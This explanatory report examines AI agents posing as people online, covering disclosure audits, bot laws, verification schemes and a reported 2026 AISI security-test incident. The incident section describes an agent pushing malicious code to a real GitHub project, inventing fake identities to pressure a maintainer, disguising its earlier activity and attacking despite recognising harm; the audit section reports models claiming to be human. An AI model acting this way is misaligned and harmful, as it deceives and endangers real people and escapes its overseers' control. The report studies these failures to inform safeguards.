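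In both studies, the operator could at least be blamed for the instruction. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, tested eight leading models on tasks where they could act as well as talk. All eight hid that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when the task rewarded it. If Priya told her agent only to win over as many neighbours as possible, it might pose as a person without her asking or knowing.

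Developers have since released newer models, which may behave better. None of the audits tested a model in a group. When a forum member asks an account whether it is human, other members can see the answer, so a single reply could inform or mislead many people.

### Fake accounts in a security test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent created false identities and used them on a real person without being told to deceive anyone. The institute was testing whether seven models could solve a hacking challenge by finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

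One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, decided to look for a way in through a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted a change containing malicious code. The change needed a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

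The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed the agent only because its traffic went through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting harm. In 10 of the 122 runs, the agent acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs overall. The other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

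The fake accounts were a small case of synthetic consensus, because the maintainer appeared to be hearing from several people who all wanted the change. But AISI, the operator, did not intend to mislead him. California's law depends on what the bot's user intends, so it would be hard to apply even if the agent had been selling something. A duty never to deny being an AI would have made no difference unless the maintainer had asked. GitHub's terms of service did apply, and GitHub confirmed that the agent had broken them.

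#### What the agent thought about the maintainer

Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. It did so partly because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers keep such files. Like a forum member who takes a real person for a bot, the agent mistook a human for an AI, and it used this mistake to justify an attack.

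Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the agent from submitting the malicious code. During a long task, a model's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the submission and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the real internet.

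Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet about four additions were enough for it to answer more often than not, when the researchers stopped to ask, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful if asked.

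Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that it could carry on. That is a reasonable description of the pattern, though they admit they have only indirect evidence that it comes from training that favours finishing the task. The finding also makes the disclosure audits less reassuring, because a model that answers honestly when asked about its identity may still behave deceptively during a long task in which nobody asks.

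#### How general the behaviour is

The researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often models would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fake.

Anthropic's later models did far better, with rates of 1% or less. However, they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing them, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

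The conditions in July were unusual because the public cannot use these models with the filters off, and because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. But in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still targeted outsiders. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

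### Enforcement

Mondaq's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* explains that the law gives private citizens no right to sue, although they or a regulator might try the state's unfair competition law. The bot law also exempts platforms, so a prosecutor has to pursue the person behind the account, who may be anonymous or abroad.

The EU's approach is easier to enforce in one respect, because AI agents have far fewer suppliers than users. A regulator can buy an agent, test whether it identifies itself, and act against the supplier without tracing any forum accounts. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to SAIG. But national authorities have to impose them, and in April 2026 the Netherlands was still consulting the public on a law to give its regulators that job.

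Suppliers can't meet this duty just by training a model to be honest, given how easily one sentence from an operator changed the answers in *RealityTest*. Having the software around the model add a notice to every post would be more reliable, because neither the model nor the customer could remove the notice. But anyone who builds an agent from a freely downloadable model can leave that software out.

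Reddit requires accounts that show signs of automation to prove that a person is behind them, and may restrict those that fail, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The signs include how quickly an account tries to post. Most users will never see such a request. Those who do can use a face scan or a passkey (a login key stored on a phone or computer) without giving Reddit their name.

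This check is much less intrusive than a personhood credential, but it proves less, because an operator could use the same phone for several accounts. The operator could also let an agent run them, as with a credential. The check will catch an operator with 5,000 accounts much more easily than one with six.

### Identifiers that software can read

A forum's software might need to leave agents out of a vote or alert a moderator when one joins, and a label written for people doesn't help it do that. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving individual running copies of an AI system their own identifiers, linked to information about the system. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed adding a digital record of who authorised an agent and what it may do, built on the technology that lets people log in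 to one website with an account from another.

On Priya's forum, her agent's supplier could give it an identifier, and Priya could digitally sign a statement allowing it to post there about the plan until the council meets. The agent would present both when it logs in. The forum's software would check the signatures, label every post as coming from an AI authorised by a resident, and refuse posts after the deadline. The company that verified Priya could keep her name private and reveal it only under conditions set in advance, such as a court order. If the agent started making up flood risks, the forum could cancel its access and complain to that company, which would know whose agent it was.

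The identifier could also show that two accounts belonged to the same person, which a label that says only "AI" cannot do. If Priya authorised six agents, the forum could display them as one participant without knowing her name.

A missing identifier is only weak evidence that an account belongs to a person, though, because a dishonest operator can run an agent through an ordinary web browser and leave the identifier out. To prevent this, a forum would have to require either an agent's identifier or a human's credential from everyone, which would bring back the privacy problems of personhood credentials.

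Agents can also create their own accounts, as Mythos 5 did. An identifier on the account AISI knew about would not have appeared on the false identities the agent invented later. An identifier tied to an account could also have pointed to the wrong agent, because one agent in the test left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and other agents found and used them. In response to the incident, AISI is tightening control over which parts of the internet its test agents can reach and adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.
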